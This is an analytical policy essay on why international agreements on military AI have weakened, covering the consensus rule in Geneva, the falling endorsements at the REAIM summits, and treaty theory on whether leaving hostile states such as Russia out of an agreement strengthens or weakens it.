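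So Russia's absence would not have produced a mandate for a treaty, because the United States could still have blocked one. Without Russia, governments might have agreed to negotiate a text that included prohibitions, while leaving its legal status undecided. That would have given supporters of a treaty a better starting point, but still some way from what they wanted.

The final mandate goes slightly further than the previous one. From 2024 to 2026 the experts could only formulate "elements" of an instrument, whereas in 2027 and 2028 they are to draft the instrument itself. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference, called this a significant step forward. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that governments had not agreed to negotiate binding rules. Any party can still prevent the group from finishing its work.

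### Why does the voting rule matter so much?

The General Assembly and the treaty's parties have considered similar questions about autonomous weapons, but the Assembly decides by vote and the parties by consensus. In December 2025, 164 states voted for an Assembly resolution urging the parties to finish their preparatory work "with a view to future negotiations". It passed even though Russia, North Korea and the United States voted against it. Eleven months later, the parties could not agree to use the word "negotiate" in the expert group's mandate.

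The comparison is imperfect. The Assembly only recommended a course of action, while the treaty's parties were deciding what their own experts would do, and some governments may vote more freely when a text has fewer consequences. The treaty also has fewer members than the UN. But most of the parties that spoke in Geneva wanted binding rules too, so the voting rule explains much of the difference.

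An objecting government has more bargaining power under the consensus rule than in the Assembly. In the Assembly, the sponsors can change a sentence to win a few more votes, or keep it and accept a smaller majority. Once they have enough votes, one more objection matters little. Under the consensus rule, a concession to one government helps the sponsors only if every other objector is also satisfied. A government that holds out until the final night of talks can keep asking for more, because everyone else then has to choose between its terms and no agreement.

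Russia has benefited from both consensus and voting. Its resolution on civilian AI passed although 57 countries voted against it. Under a consensus rule, any one of them could have blocked it.

#### Can consensus produce anything useful?

Consensus has produced some useful results. In 2019 the members of the GGE on LAWS, including Russia and the United States, agreed that humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons. They also agreed that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability "cannot be transferred to machines". These principles are general, but other governments can hold Russia to them in a way they cannot hold it to a resolution it opposed.

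In August 2025 the General Assembly also agreed, without a vote, to set up its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel has 40 members from around the world, who report on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI. Russia, Iran and North Korea could each have asked for a vote, but none did.

This agreement was easier to reach because the new bodies deal only with civilian AI and the panel cannot tell governments what to do. An objector in the Assembly would also have had little to gain, because the others could have outvoted it. The parties to the weapons treaty cannot resort to a vote.

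Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could take the subject to the UN General Assembly, where Russia could not block the start of negotiations. The Assembly held two days of talks on these weapons in New York in May 2025, with 96 states present. Bruun and colleagues report that, at the time, most governments still preferred to leave the main work to the expert group in Geneva. Supporters now have more reason to consider the Assembly, but Russia could refuse to join any treaty negotiated there.

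### Where will governments meet next?

On 23 November 2026, two days after the conference in Geneva ended, Guterres called on governments to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year. He wanted independent oversight to support it, Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (November 2026). If governments take up the idea, they will have to decide whether to require consensus. They could easily end up dropping the oversight provisions to win every state's approval, but the countries the framework most needs might not join if it is adopted by a majority.

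Switzerland does not seem to have announced whether it will invite Russia, Iran or North Korea to the 2027 AI summit in Geneva, and its past practice is mixed. It did not invite Russia to the conference on peace in Ukraine that it held in June 2024, but it hosts UN meetings where Russian diplomats negotiate on weapons. Switzerland, Russia and Iran all endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, and leaving those two countries out in 2027 would reverse India's decision to include them.

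## Have the agreements made without them held?

The texts still exist, but fewer governments now support them. About 60 governments had endorsed the REAIM summit's document when the Seoul meeting closed in 2024, but only 35 had endorsed the A Coruña summit's document when that meeting closed in 2026. In 2025, US-led work on the Political Declaration stopped, and the United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris statement on civilian AI. Russia, Iran and North Korea caused little of this directly. A change in US policy explains more of it, but not China's refusals or the reasons Britain gave for not signing.

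### REAIM's falling numbers

| Summit | States attending | Endorsements | Notable refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | 80 | 57 | Brazil, India, South Africa |
| Seoul, 2024 | More than 90 | About 60 | China, India, Israel |
| A Coruña, 2026 | 85 | 35 at the close, 45 later | China, United States |

Attendance has hardly changed. Governments still want to discuss military AI, but fewer of them are willing to put their names to the result.

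The size of the fall depends on the date of the count. Forty states had endorsed the Pathways to Action by late February 2026, according to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from a school of international studies in Singapore. Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs now lists 45, about a quarter fewer than in Seoul. But the Seoul figure dates from the day that summit ended, so it is fairer to compare it with the 35 states that had endorsed the Pathways at the same stage.

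About two-thirds of the 45 countries that have endorsed the Pathways to Action are European, and only three of the 45 (Britain, France and Pakistan) have nuclear weapons. The document is the first REAIM text that neither the United States nor China has endorsed.

### Why did Brazil, India and South Africa hold back in 2023?

Brazil, India and South Africa supported the first summit but were wary of building norms outside the UN, according to Just Security. Russia makes a similar argument about the proper forum. Unlike Russia, these three governments attended the summit in The Hague and did not dispute the guest list with the hosts.

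They objected that the summit was outside the UN, and inviting Russia would not have changed that. The organisers hoped that all three would endorse the Seoul text, but India again did not. The Netherlands and South Korea answered the objection better by taking the subject to the General Assembly than they could have by changing the summits.

### Why did China refuse in 2024?

China endorsed the Call to Action in 2023 but not the Blueprint a year later. It was one of roughly 30 states that sent a government representative to Seoul without backing the Blueprint, as Lee reported in *Sixty countries endorse 'blueprint' for AI use in military; China opts out*. The Reuters report on A Coruña wrongly implies that China had refused both.

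According to Just Security, China objected mainly to the language on keeping humans involved in decisions about using nuclear weapons. This is a little surprising, since China was one of the 35 countries that had negotiated the Blueprint before the summit. It may have changed its mind, or it may never have accepted that passage.

China apparently would not agree in a REAIM document that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but it does not seem to have objected to the principle itself. In November 2024, two months after the Seoul summit, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden affirmed the principle at a meeting in Lima.

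China also did not endorse the Pathways to Action, which RSIS points out has no passage on nuclear weapons, so the nuclear language was not the only obstacle. In an official account of the A Coruña summit, reproduced in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, the Chinese foreign ministry said that weapons should always remain under human control and that the UN should play its part, but did not explain the refusal.

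Jin Liang, a reporter for the Beijing Daily, offered some reasons, writing that China found "responsible use" too vague, feared that the rules would lock in Western dominance, and wanted room to develop its own military AI. These are a journalist's reasons and not the government's, though the first two are close to complaints that Russia and Iran have made officially. China, unlike Russia, had attended all three summits, so taking part does not resolve these complaints.

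### What went wrong in A Coruña?

Several delegates and other attendees told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements, according to the report in Dawn. In the weeks before the summit, Europeans had worried that the United States might annex Greenland. RSIS also mentions disputes over the war in Ukraine and the regulation of large technology companies.

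Twenty-two of the European Union's 27 members still signed, according to the Spanish list, including Denmark, which Greenland is part of. The tension may have delayed some signatures more than it prevented them.

The American refusal is easier to explain, because it followed a change in defence policy. The United States had endorsed the first two REAIM texts, but in January 2026 its defence department published an AI strategy calling for "hard-nosed realism" to replace "utopian idealism". Just Security reported that the phrase "responsible AI" appears only in a subtitle of the strategy, and that the only stated limit on using AI is that the use must be lawful.

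The content of the text put off some other governments. Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) who advised on the process, told Reuters that some states were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. Her colleague Giacomo Persi Paoli had warned in Seoul that many countries might not want to engage if the process went "too fast, too soon". The commitments in the Pathways to Action are weak. If even these were too much for half the governments present, an agreement with real limits on military AI would have far fewer members.

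The timing may have mattered too. Spain was due to host the summit in the second half of 2025, and RSIS argues that governments lost some momentum during the delay.

Some observers instead blame the UN General Assembly's new military AI talks. RSIS calls this misleading, because REAIM's founders also sponsor the UN resolutions. Their sponsorship shows that they see the summits and the UN talks as complementary, but other governments may not. A government that prefers the UN can now support work on military AI there and ignore the summits, which it could not do in 2023.

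REAIM's expert commission had recommended more than governments would accept. By RSIS's count, the Pathways to Action includes only two of the commission's five core recommendations. Governments left out a legally binding agreement on human control over nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for dialogue, and a central network of experts. They also did not announce a fourth summit.

### How did the Political Declaration process end?

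The Political Declaration had the most promising follow-up of the three tracks. After the first plenary in March 2024, the endorsing states set up working groups on assurance (roughly, showing that a system works as intended), accountability and oversight. The governments met in private, where they could speak more frankly than at the UN, according to Just Security.

The process depended heavily on the US government. It stopped when the administration changed in 2025, and no other endorser seems to have taken it over.

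The endorsements did not lapse. Defence ministries that endorsed the declaration can still follow its ten measures, and their critics can still cite them. But the endorsers no longer have the meetings where they compared their practices, which were the closest the declaration came to monitoring its members.

Russia, Iran and North Korea had no part in ending the process. They never joined the declaration, so they could not have obstructed its working groups. The United States, which had sponsored the declaration, ended the process after an election brought in a new government, which had also turned against similar work at the UN.

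### Why did the United States and Britain refuse to sign in Paris?

The United States and Britain refused to sign the civilian summit declaration in February 2025, while China, France, India and Canada all signed. The refusals were awkward for the summit series because Britain had founded it and American companies built most of the leading models.

US officials disliked some of the wording, reportedly including the phrase "sustainable and inclusive AI", and Vice President JD Vance warned against regulation that "strangles" the technology, according to City AM's *UK and US refuse to sign AI summit agreement*. A British government spokesman said that Britain agreed with much of the text, but that it lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not properly address the harder questions of national security.

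The United States feared too much regulation, while Britain said the statement did not address security enough. Britain's complaint has some merit, because the governments meeting in Paris had dropped most of the concerns they had raised at Bletchley.

Britain may also have been unwilling to sign without the United States. Peter Kyle, the technology minister, called the United States an "unignorable force" the day before, while Britain was still negotiating over the text. The prime minister's spokesman denied any link and said that officials did not know the American reasons. That is hard to believe, since City AM reported that the American objections were already public.

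The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris declaration, but both endorsed the New Delhi Declaration a year later. By then the summits' focus had moved even further from frontier risks, so the text Britain endorsed had less of what it had said was missing from the Paris one.

### How much of this can be blamed on the three absent states?

Russia was absent from all three REAIM summits, so its absence alone cannot explain why endorsements fell at the third after staying at about 60 for the first two.

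Russia's absence could still have done some harm by making REAIM look less legitimate. Just Security noted before the Seoul summit that many still saw the process as mainly Western and missing a major military power. This may have made it easier for a country like India to stay out. But many non-Western governments endorsed the first two texts, and the same criticism could be made as easily in 2024 as in 2026.

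Fear of Russia is a more plausible explanation, and it is part of the "prisoner's dilemma" that Dutch defence minister Brekelmans described in A Coruña. If a government expects Russia to field weapons that choose their own targets, it will be reluctant to promise that its own forces will adopt such weapons slowly.

If this fear were decisive, one would expect the countries closest to Russia to be the most reluctant. The evidence from the Spanish list is mixed:

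- Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland all border Russia, and none of them is on the list.
- Finland, Norway, Georgia and Ukraine border Russia too, and all four endorsed the text.

Ukraine's endorsement is the most striking, because it is fighting Russia and has strong reason to avoid limits on its weapons. The four missing governments also rely heavily on American protection, so they may have worried more about offending Washington than about restraining their armies. It is not clear which concern mattered, or whether all four attended.

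Fear of Russia also does not fit the timing very well, because Russia had already been at war in Ukraine for a year when 57 states endorsed the first text. That fear could matter more now that drones and targeting software have improved and the 2026 text is more detailed. But the change in American policy and the quarrel between the United States and Europe are both new, and delegates cited the quarrel. Fear of Russia probably made some governments more cautious without being the main reason for the drop.

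Brekelmans argued that seeing rivals move fast made it more urgent both to develop AI and to work on its responsible use. In Seoul he had told Reuters that "we will never have the whole world on board" and that governments needed to discuss what to do about those who did not comply. None of the three REAIM texts covers how to respond to non-compliance.

Even less evidence connects Iran and North Korea with these setbacks. Neither Reuters nor RSIS mentioned them in explaining the result in A Coruña, and nobody seems to have cited them as a reason for refusing to sign in Paris.

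### Have armed forces changed what they do?

A good way to judge whether these agreements work is to ask whether any army tested a system more thoroughly, changed a procedure or delayed a purchase because its government had endorsed one. Counting endorsements is a poor way to judge, because a text with 35 serious members could do more good than one with 60 indifferent ones.

No clear example of this has become public. Just Security and RSIS both assessed REAIM's record in early 2026, and neither named one. Examples may still exist, since most such decisions are classified and a ministry might not credit a declaration for a change it was already considering.

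The best place to look for evidence is probably *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance*, a study that UNIDIR launched in A Coruña. It collects existing national policies on military AI and governments' views on buying systems, responding to incidents and managing crises. UNIDIR (2026) describes it as a report on how states put principles of responsible AI into practice. But a national policy that matches a REAIM principle is weak evidence that REAIM caused it.

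The US defence department adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020, three years before the Political Declaration, so endorsing it mostly committed the United States to what it was already doing. Other endorsers may have had more to change. Steene and Jenks stress that endorsing the declaration also meant working to get the armed forces to adopt its measures, and at a UN side event its supporters promoted expert exchanges and training to help states do so. If the declaration changed how any military operates, it most likely did so in smaller ones without rules of their own, through this kind of help.

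The American strategy of January 2026, by contrast, changed the country's approach to military AI within three years of the Political Declaration, which the United States itself wrote. Its public commitment does not seem to have held it back much. The strategy does not necessarily break the declaration, because internal rules on testing and oversight could still be in force. But these texts were supposed to work through reputation, and that did little to keep even their main sponsor interested.

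The summits have clearly produced more discussion and advice. After the first summit, the Netherlands and South Korea organised regional workshops in Singapore, Santiago, Istanbul and Nairobi. UNIDIR and the UN human rights office have since launched voluntary guidelines for companies that supply military AI, with Microsoft among the collaborators. This work could later help governments limit military AI, especially those that are only beginning to write rules, but it does not itself impose limits.

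### What has grown up beside these agreements?

By late 2026, the United States and China had begun to deal with AI risks between themselves. After a September summit, the White House announced a communication channel for serious incidents and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which President Trump prefers to call "super intelligence". The Chinese government published almost the same wording but kept the term AI, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that neither side made clear what would count as an incident or what it would tell the other.

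Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said more generally that the two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control", without mentioning armed forces.

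If Bessent's account is right, the two governments agreed in private to something close to the central idea of REAIM, nine months after both had declined to endorse it in A Coruña. They have the largest military AI programmes, so even a vague understanding between them could matter more than dozens of other signatures. But Bessent's account is only an oral report of a conversation, and other governments cannot hold either side to an unpublished text.

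Russia is not part of this dialogue, though it has contact with both powers. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin announced agreements in China on the same day, covering energy and nuclear risks, according to Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026). Bessent described the understanding on military AI as between Trump and Xi only.

Smaller groups of governments have meanwhile returned to the dangers of frontier models. In September 2026, leaders from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It calls for mandatory testing before release and suggests exploring an international institution that could set and verify standards. South Africa and Türkiye joined, as did Kazakhstan, a close partner of Russia. Russia, Iran, North Korea, the United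 States and China are not listed, although any country's leader can still endorse the call.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. Its signatories promised to work towards a common way of evaluating frontier models and to share warnings about serious incidents. Developers also committed to being able to shut down models under their control, including during training. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway were the first to sign, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also lists Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain.

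Only nine countries backed the Paris Call, compared with the 90 that endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, but it is much closer to what governments set out to do at Bletchley, though still voluntary. According to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), developers will support independent testing only "where appropriate", and the French group CeSIA complained that the text lacks teeth.

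Companies signed the Paris Call alongside governments, so the number of countries that signed is a poor measure of its reach. Because OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral joined, it covers some of the most capable models even though the US government did not sign. The most important non-signatories are Google, Meta and the Chinese developers. The absence of Russia, Iran and North Korea matters much less because the text is about frontier models.

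## When does leaving out a hostile state strengthen an agreement?

Leaving out a hostile state can strengthen an agreement if that state would have weakened the text and the members' promises are worth keeping regardless of what it does. Leaving it out weakens the agreement if members give up something useful that the hostile state keeps. For example, an army benefits from testing its own systems even if Russia doesn't test any, but it may be at a disadvantage if it slows down its targeting decisions and Russia does not.

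Most of the research on this question concerns trade and pollution treaties, and this section borrows two terms from it. Coverage is the share of the relevant states or capabilities that an agreement includes. Depth is how far the agreement's terms depart from what its members would have done anyway. Many scholars think wider coverage usually means less depth.

### Why might a small group promise more?

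By the early 1990s, several scholars had concluded that states keep most of their treaties even though other states rarely punish violations, and inferred that enforcement matters little. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, objected that governments choose which treaties to make, so good compliance may only show that the promises were easy to keep. They compared governments to school orchestras that lose most of their rehearsals but still make few mistakes because they have switched from Mahler to easier pieces by Haydn.

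In their model, harder promises need more enforcement. Two countries charge each other tariffs of 100 per cent, and each would gain in the short run by cheating on an agreement to lower them. If they agree to cut tariffs by 5 per cent, threatening to suspend the deal for two periods is enough to deter cheating. With deeper cuts, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. Even if each country threatens to end cooperation for good, they cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

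The history of arms control partly fits this. SALT II, the 1979 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent, roughly as both sides had planned. The naval treaty that the main powers negotiated in Washington after the First World War was far more ambitious and had the most violations. Japan's cruiser Atago was a fifth larger than announced, and two American aircraft carriers were about 3,000 tons over the limit.

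The treaties at the end of the Cold War are harder to explain, because they made deep cuts with no provisions for enforcement. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet system was disappearing, so nobody can say how many weapons the Soviets would have kept without the treaties. Their reply is fair, but it makes their theory hard to disprove.

The same three scholars later argued that agreements that start with a few members tend to become deeper than those that start with many. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, explains their reasoning with eleven states, ranked from most to least willing to cooperate, that vote on one standard for everybody. If all eleven take part, the majority settles on the sixth state's preferred standard. If only the five most willing take part, they settle on the third state's preferred standard, which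 is stricter. The others can join later, once they are ready to accept that standard.

A consensus rule makes agreements even less ambitious. In 1980 the political scientist Arild Underdal proposed the law of the least ambitious programme. If all significant parties must agree, he wrote, collective action will be "limited to those measures acceptable to the least enthusiastic party". Underdal accepted that arguments, payments or pressure can sometimes change a reluctant government's position. According to Hovi and Sprinz's *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*, he later narrowed the law to "pivotal" parties, the ones an agreement cannot do without.

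Consensus can also protect an ambitious rule once it exists. Hovi and Sprinz cite the UN sanctions on Iraq after it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Any permanent member of the Security Council could have vetoed them at the start, but afterwards no member could lift them alone. The GGE on LAWS lacks this protection because its new mandate covers only 2027 and 2028, and the treaty's parties would have to agree on another.

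Russia has no veto in REAIM, so fear of a veto gives hosts little reason to leave it out. It does have a veto in the GGE, but no host can exclude it from that group. A REAIM host might still soften a draft in the hope of winning Russia's signature. Leaving Russia out would prevent this, but the host could also invite Russia and refuse to soften the draft.

### What can an outsider do to the members?

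No world authority forces states to join treaties or keep them, so an agreement has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each member must find it worthwhile to stay and comply. Barrett (1999), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, points out that a government that dislikes a treaty can refuse to join, or give notice and leave, instead of breaking it. A threat strong enough to keep members from leaving would also keep them from cheating, but such threats are hard to believe because carrying them out usually hurts the punisher too.

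The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is the best-known success. Its members threatened to restrict trade with countries outside it. The threat was credible because members wanted to stop production from moving to those countries, a problem economists call leakage. When Russia threatened not to comply, the other members hinted that they would restrict its trade, and Barrett reports that this worked.

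Supporters of an agreement on military AI cannot make a comparable threat. None of the existing texts penalizes states that stay out, and Western governments already restrict exports of advanced technology to Russia, Iran and North Korea. Those governments could offer to relax the restrictions, but they seem unlikely to do so in return for a promise about military software that nobody can inspect.

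An outsider is also more dangerous to the members of a military agreement than to those of an environmental one. A country that stays out of a pollution treaty is a free rider, enjoying cleaner air without having to cut its own pollution. The members may resent this and still be better off than with no treaty. In a weapons agreement, however, an outsider can use the members' restraint against them. If one army waits for a person to confirm each target and its enemy doesn't, the army that waits may lose soldiers as a result. Models based on pollution therefore probably understate how much an excluded rival matters.

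Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, found that such treaties can achieve little when many countries share a resource. In later work, though, Barrett argued that countries will often do better with a treaty that is "broad but shallow" than with one that is "narrow but deep". This is most likely when wider participation lowers the total cost of cooperating, as it does in limiting climate change. Free riding can continue even when every country joins, because each may promise too little, and it can be harder to notice than when only a few countries sign.

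### Do more members have to mean weaker promises?

Gilligan argues that adding members to an agreement weakens its commitments only if all members must adopt the same policy. Otherwise, a less willing state can join on easier terms without anyone else relaxing theirs. In his model, one government proposes a treaty with a separate limit for each state. The treaty takes effect only if every invited state accepts it, and members punish cheating by suspending their cooperation for a time.

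He illustrates this with five polluting countries. Without a treaty, four of them would emit 1 unit each and the fifth would emit 2, for a total of 6. A treaty with all five reduces the total to about 2.2, although the fifth country cuts its own emissions by only a third. If the other four sign a treaty without it, the total is about 3.5. The fifth country still emits 2 units, and three of the four members cut less than they would in the five-country treaty, because they get nothing from the fifth in return.

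However, the excluded country is better off outside the agreement. In Gilligan's model, it joins only because its refusal would delay the whole treaty, and Gilligan admits that this assumption is a limitation. The limitation is serious for REAIM and the Political Declaration, which went ahead without Russia and gave it no such reason to join.

The model is also less convincing for weapons than for pollution. A country that pollutes little benefits from even a small cut by a heavy polluter, but an army may not benefit from accepting stricter limits than its enemy, and it can't easily check whether the enemy keeps even the looser ones. Easier terms for some states are more promising for commitments that don't affect the balance between rivals, such as publishing a national policy or training lawyers.

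Other research suggests that coverage and depth do not always conflict. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, call the idea that they do "too simple and probably misleading", because depth has several dimensions, including how specific a text is. Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, argue that the conflict appears when a large group first negotiates a trade agreement, because its members want different things, but not in follow-up agreements. Governments are still at an early stage with military AI, so coverage and depth probably do conflict there for now.

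Governments can also divide a subject among several agreements. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) recommended separate but linked agreements for different parts of the climate problem, partly because strong trade penalties to enforce a single large treaty might not be credible. Britain did something similar on a small scale when it included China in only part of the Bletchley summit.

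### Can a small group start a norm that spreads?

A small group of governments may hope that the rest of the world will eventually follow it. Research on international norms describes a common pattern in which campaigners persuade a few governments and support grows slowly until it reaches a tipping point. Other governments then join quickly because they want to belong and to be well regarded.

A norm rarely reaches its tipping point before about a third of the world's states have adopted it. For example, twenty states had accepted women's suffrage by 1930, more than eighty years after the campaign for it began in the United States, and some 48 more did so in the next twenty years.

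A third of the UN's members would be about 64 states, and the first two REAIM texts came close to that before support fell in A Coruña. But the number is only a rough guide, and it also matters which states join. A norm needs support from some, though not all, of the states that could defeat its purpose by staying out, usually those that make or use the weapons in question. For limits on how armies use AI in combat, these states plainly include Russia, the United States and China. Even if 64 governments with small armies agreed on such limits, these three powers might feel little pressure to follow.

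Petrova argues that new norms can take off because of great-power opposition when campaigners and leading governments work actively for change. She studied the bans on landmines and cluster munitions, which the United States, Russia and China all opposed.

REAIM would find it hard to copy the campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions. Those campaigns each stigmatised a particular weapon, whereas supporters of "responsible use" accept that armies will use AI and ask them to use it carefully. Russia would also be hard to shame for its absence, because it was not invited.

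### Comparing a small agreement with a broad one

One way to weigh coverage against depth is to let an agreement's effect equal coverage × depth × compliance. Coverage and compliance are shares between 0 and 1, and depth is a score from 0 to 10. All the numbers here are invented.

| Agreement | Coverage | Depth | Compliance | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small and deep | 0.40 | 8 | 0.8 | 2.56 |
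| Broad and shallow | 0.95 | 3 | 0.9 | 2.57 |
| Broad and shallow, with poor compliance | 0.95 | 3 | 0.6 | 1.71 |

The small and broad agreements start with almost the same effect. If some governments sign the broad one and then ignore it, lowering compliance to 0.6, it loses a third of its effect.

The formula also gives a rough limit on what a host should concede to a newcomer. Suppose the small group is considering a rival with 15 per cent of the relevant capability, which would raise coverage from 0.40 to 0.55. If compliance stays at 0.8, the group can let depth fall from 8 to about 5.8 before the agreement does less than it did without the rival. If the rival demands a larger cut, the group should leave it out, at least by this measure.

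But the formula measures a state's importance by its share of the world's capability, and a particular member may expect to fight a state with a small share. It also treats depth and compliance as independent, whereas Downs and colleagues would expect compliance to fall as depth rises. Finally, it assumes that partial success has partial value, but a promise to keep humans in control of nuclear launch decisions would have little value if governments kept it only 80 per cent of the time.

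Outsiders may also take the members' restraint as an opportunity to build more weapons, which would make the agreement's real effect smaller than the formula's estimate. But a weak agreement that includes an enemy may have a benefit the formula leaves out, because officials who have met are more likely to know whom to call in a crisis.

The formula also leaves out time. *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* presents a model in which narrow, deep agreements last a long time and broad, shallow ones are short-lived. If the small agreement in the table lasted ten years and the broad one five, the small one would do about twice as much good in total. But the model is about environmental problems such as climate change. In a narrow, deep military agreement, fear of an outsider could give members a reason to leave early.

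### When would a member leave?

The effect of that fear can be put into a second formula. A member stays as long as s is at least c + p·e, where:

- s is the value of staying in the agreement;
- c is the ordinary cost of restraint;
- p is the chance of fighting the outsider;
- e is the added harm from facing the outsider while restrained.

With the invented values s = 4, c = 2 and e = 10, a member with a one in ten chance of fighting the outsider has a total expected loss of 3, which is less than s, so it stays. A member with a three in ten chance has an expected loss of 5, so it leaves. Members leave when p, their chance of fighting the outsider, is above 0.2.

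When a hostile state stays outside an agreement, the members closest to it are the first to leave, as several of Russia's neighbours have done with the landmine treaty. The agreement can keep most of its members and still lose those whose restraint would matter most in a war.

One departure can also lead to others. Suppose an agreement has five members whose chances of fighting the outsider are 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.18 and 0.30, and each departure lowers the value of staying by 0.3 for the remaining members.

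| Step | Value of staying | Members leave if p exceeds | Who leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 0.20 | The member at 0.30 |
| 2 | 3.7 | 0.17 | The member at 0.18 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 0.14 | The member at 0.15 |
| 4 | 3.1 | 0.11 | Nobody |

Only one member had a reason to leave at the start, but three of the five have gone by the end.

Including the hostile state could prevent this, even if the members only half trusted it. If it accepted the same restraint and the members were sure it would comply, e might fall from 10 to 2, and all five would stay. If they thought it as likely to cheat as to comply, they would expect an e of about 6, which would put the dividing line at 0.33, and even the member at 0.30 would narrowly stay. But a false promise can do more harm than no promise, because a member that believes it may prepare less for war.

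The value of staying also depends on domestic politics. *The Breakdown of International Treaties*, an article in the Notre Dame Law Review, argues that treaties are most likely to break down if governments approved them with hardly any domestic struggle. No interest groups have fought for such a treaty, so few are ready to defend it later. The article's examples are investment treaties and the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court.

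A government can endorse a REAIM text without a vote in parliament and with hardly any public debate, so few voters or companies would notice if a new government dropped it. This explanation fits the change in American policy better than the formula does, since being left exposed to Russia by restraint was not why the United States turned away from REAIM.

### Three kinds of commitment

How much an agreement loses by leaving out a hostile state depends on what its members promise. Military AI agreements can include good practice that helps the state adopting it, restraint that benefits a state only if its rivals reciprocate, and shared information. The table applies the exit formula to each, with s = 4 throughout and invented values for c and e.

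| Commitment | Example | c | e | Members leave if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good practice | Testing a system before use | 0.5 | 0 | Never |
| Shared information | Reporting failures to other members | 1 | 5 | 0.6 |
| Reciprocal restraint | Having a person confirm every target | 2 | 10 | 0.2 |

Good practice is worth having whatever the enemy does. A commander does not want a drone that attacks friendly troops, even if Russia's drones are unreliable. According to Horowitz and Kahn in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, armed forces now want to learn how to use AI safely and effectively. Leaving out Russia, Iran and North Korea does little harm to an agreement on good practice. The main loss is that those states' systems may stay poorly tested, and a malfunction in one could start a crisis that harms everyone.

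If good practice benefits the army that adopts it, a large defence ministry may not need an agreement. A smaller one can use an agreement to learn from others which tests work, and its officials can cite an international text when a general wants to skip them. Such an agreement is shallow by Downs and colleagues' definition, but it can still be useful. In a long war, e may rise above zero, because months of testing could delay a weapon that soldiers need.

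Leaving out a hostile state does the most damage to agreements that depend on **reciprocal restraint**. A government that slows down its targeting or gives up a type of autonomous weapon accepts a disadvantage against any enemy that does not. Its generals will point out that Russia has promised nothing. Such an agreement among friendly states might survive in peacetime, but it would be under the most strain when members thought a war was coming.

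Some promises that look like reciprocal restraint also protect the state that makes them, so a hostile outsider matters less. For example, some nuclear-armed states have already committed to keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons without waiting for all the others, presumably because a launch caused by a software error would be a disaster for them too.

Leaving out a hostile state probably improves **shared information** about weaknesses in governments' own systems, because they will be franker without an enemy in the room. But some information is useful mainly if the hostile state receives it. If a drone crosses a border because of a software fault, the government that launched it needs to tell the country on the other side, since telling only its allies would not prevent retaliation. A group could keep its test results private and still set up a separate emergency line to Moscow.

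### Should governments go ahead or bring everyone in?

Writing for the Council on Foreign Relations the week after the A Coruña summit, Horowitz and Kahn argue that middle powers should go ahead with REAIM, which those countries created and have led from the start. They say the United States and China should always be welcome, but the organisers should not worry about how far the two take part. They do not discuss whether to invite Russia.

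They want REAIM to concentrate on confidence-building measures and on helping armed forces, especially in the Global South, develop the skills and rules they need. It could also take over some of the training and advice that the Political Declaration's supporters used to offer. They warn that waiting for American policy to settle risks leaving armies to adopt AI with haphazard rules or none, and diplomats to negotiate limits that have little to do with how the technology works.

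This is a good argument for an agreement on good practice, where members benefit from each other's experience even without the great powers. It is much weaker for an agreement on reciprocal restraint, and Horowitz and Kahn do not really claim otherwise. They want to reduce the risks without preventing states from using AI, and they concede that going ahead without the great powers could make a broad international consensus less likely. Middle powers could also train each other's officers for years without getting closer to an understanding with Russia.

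In his 2025 report on military AI, the UN Secretary-General argued that meaningful participation by all states was essential for reaching a shared understanding and reducing the risks. States had mostly discussed the subject outside the UN. He also wanted companies and researchers involved, because much of the expertise lies outside governments. Many poorer states would need help to take part.

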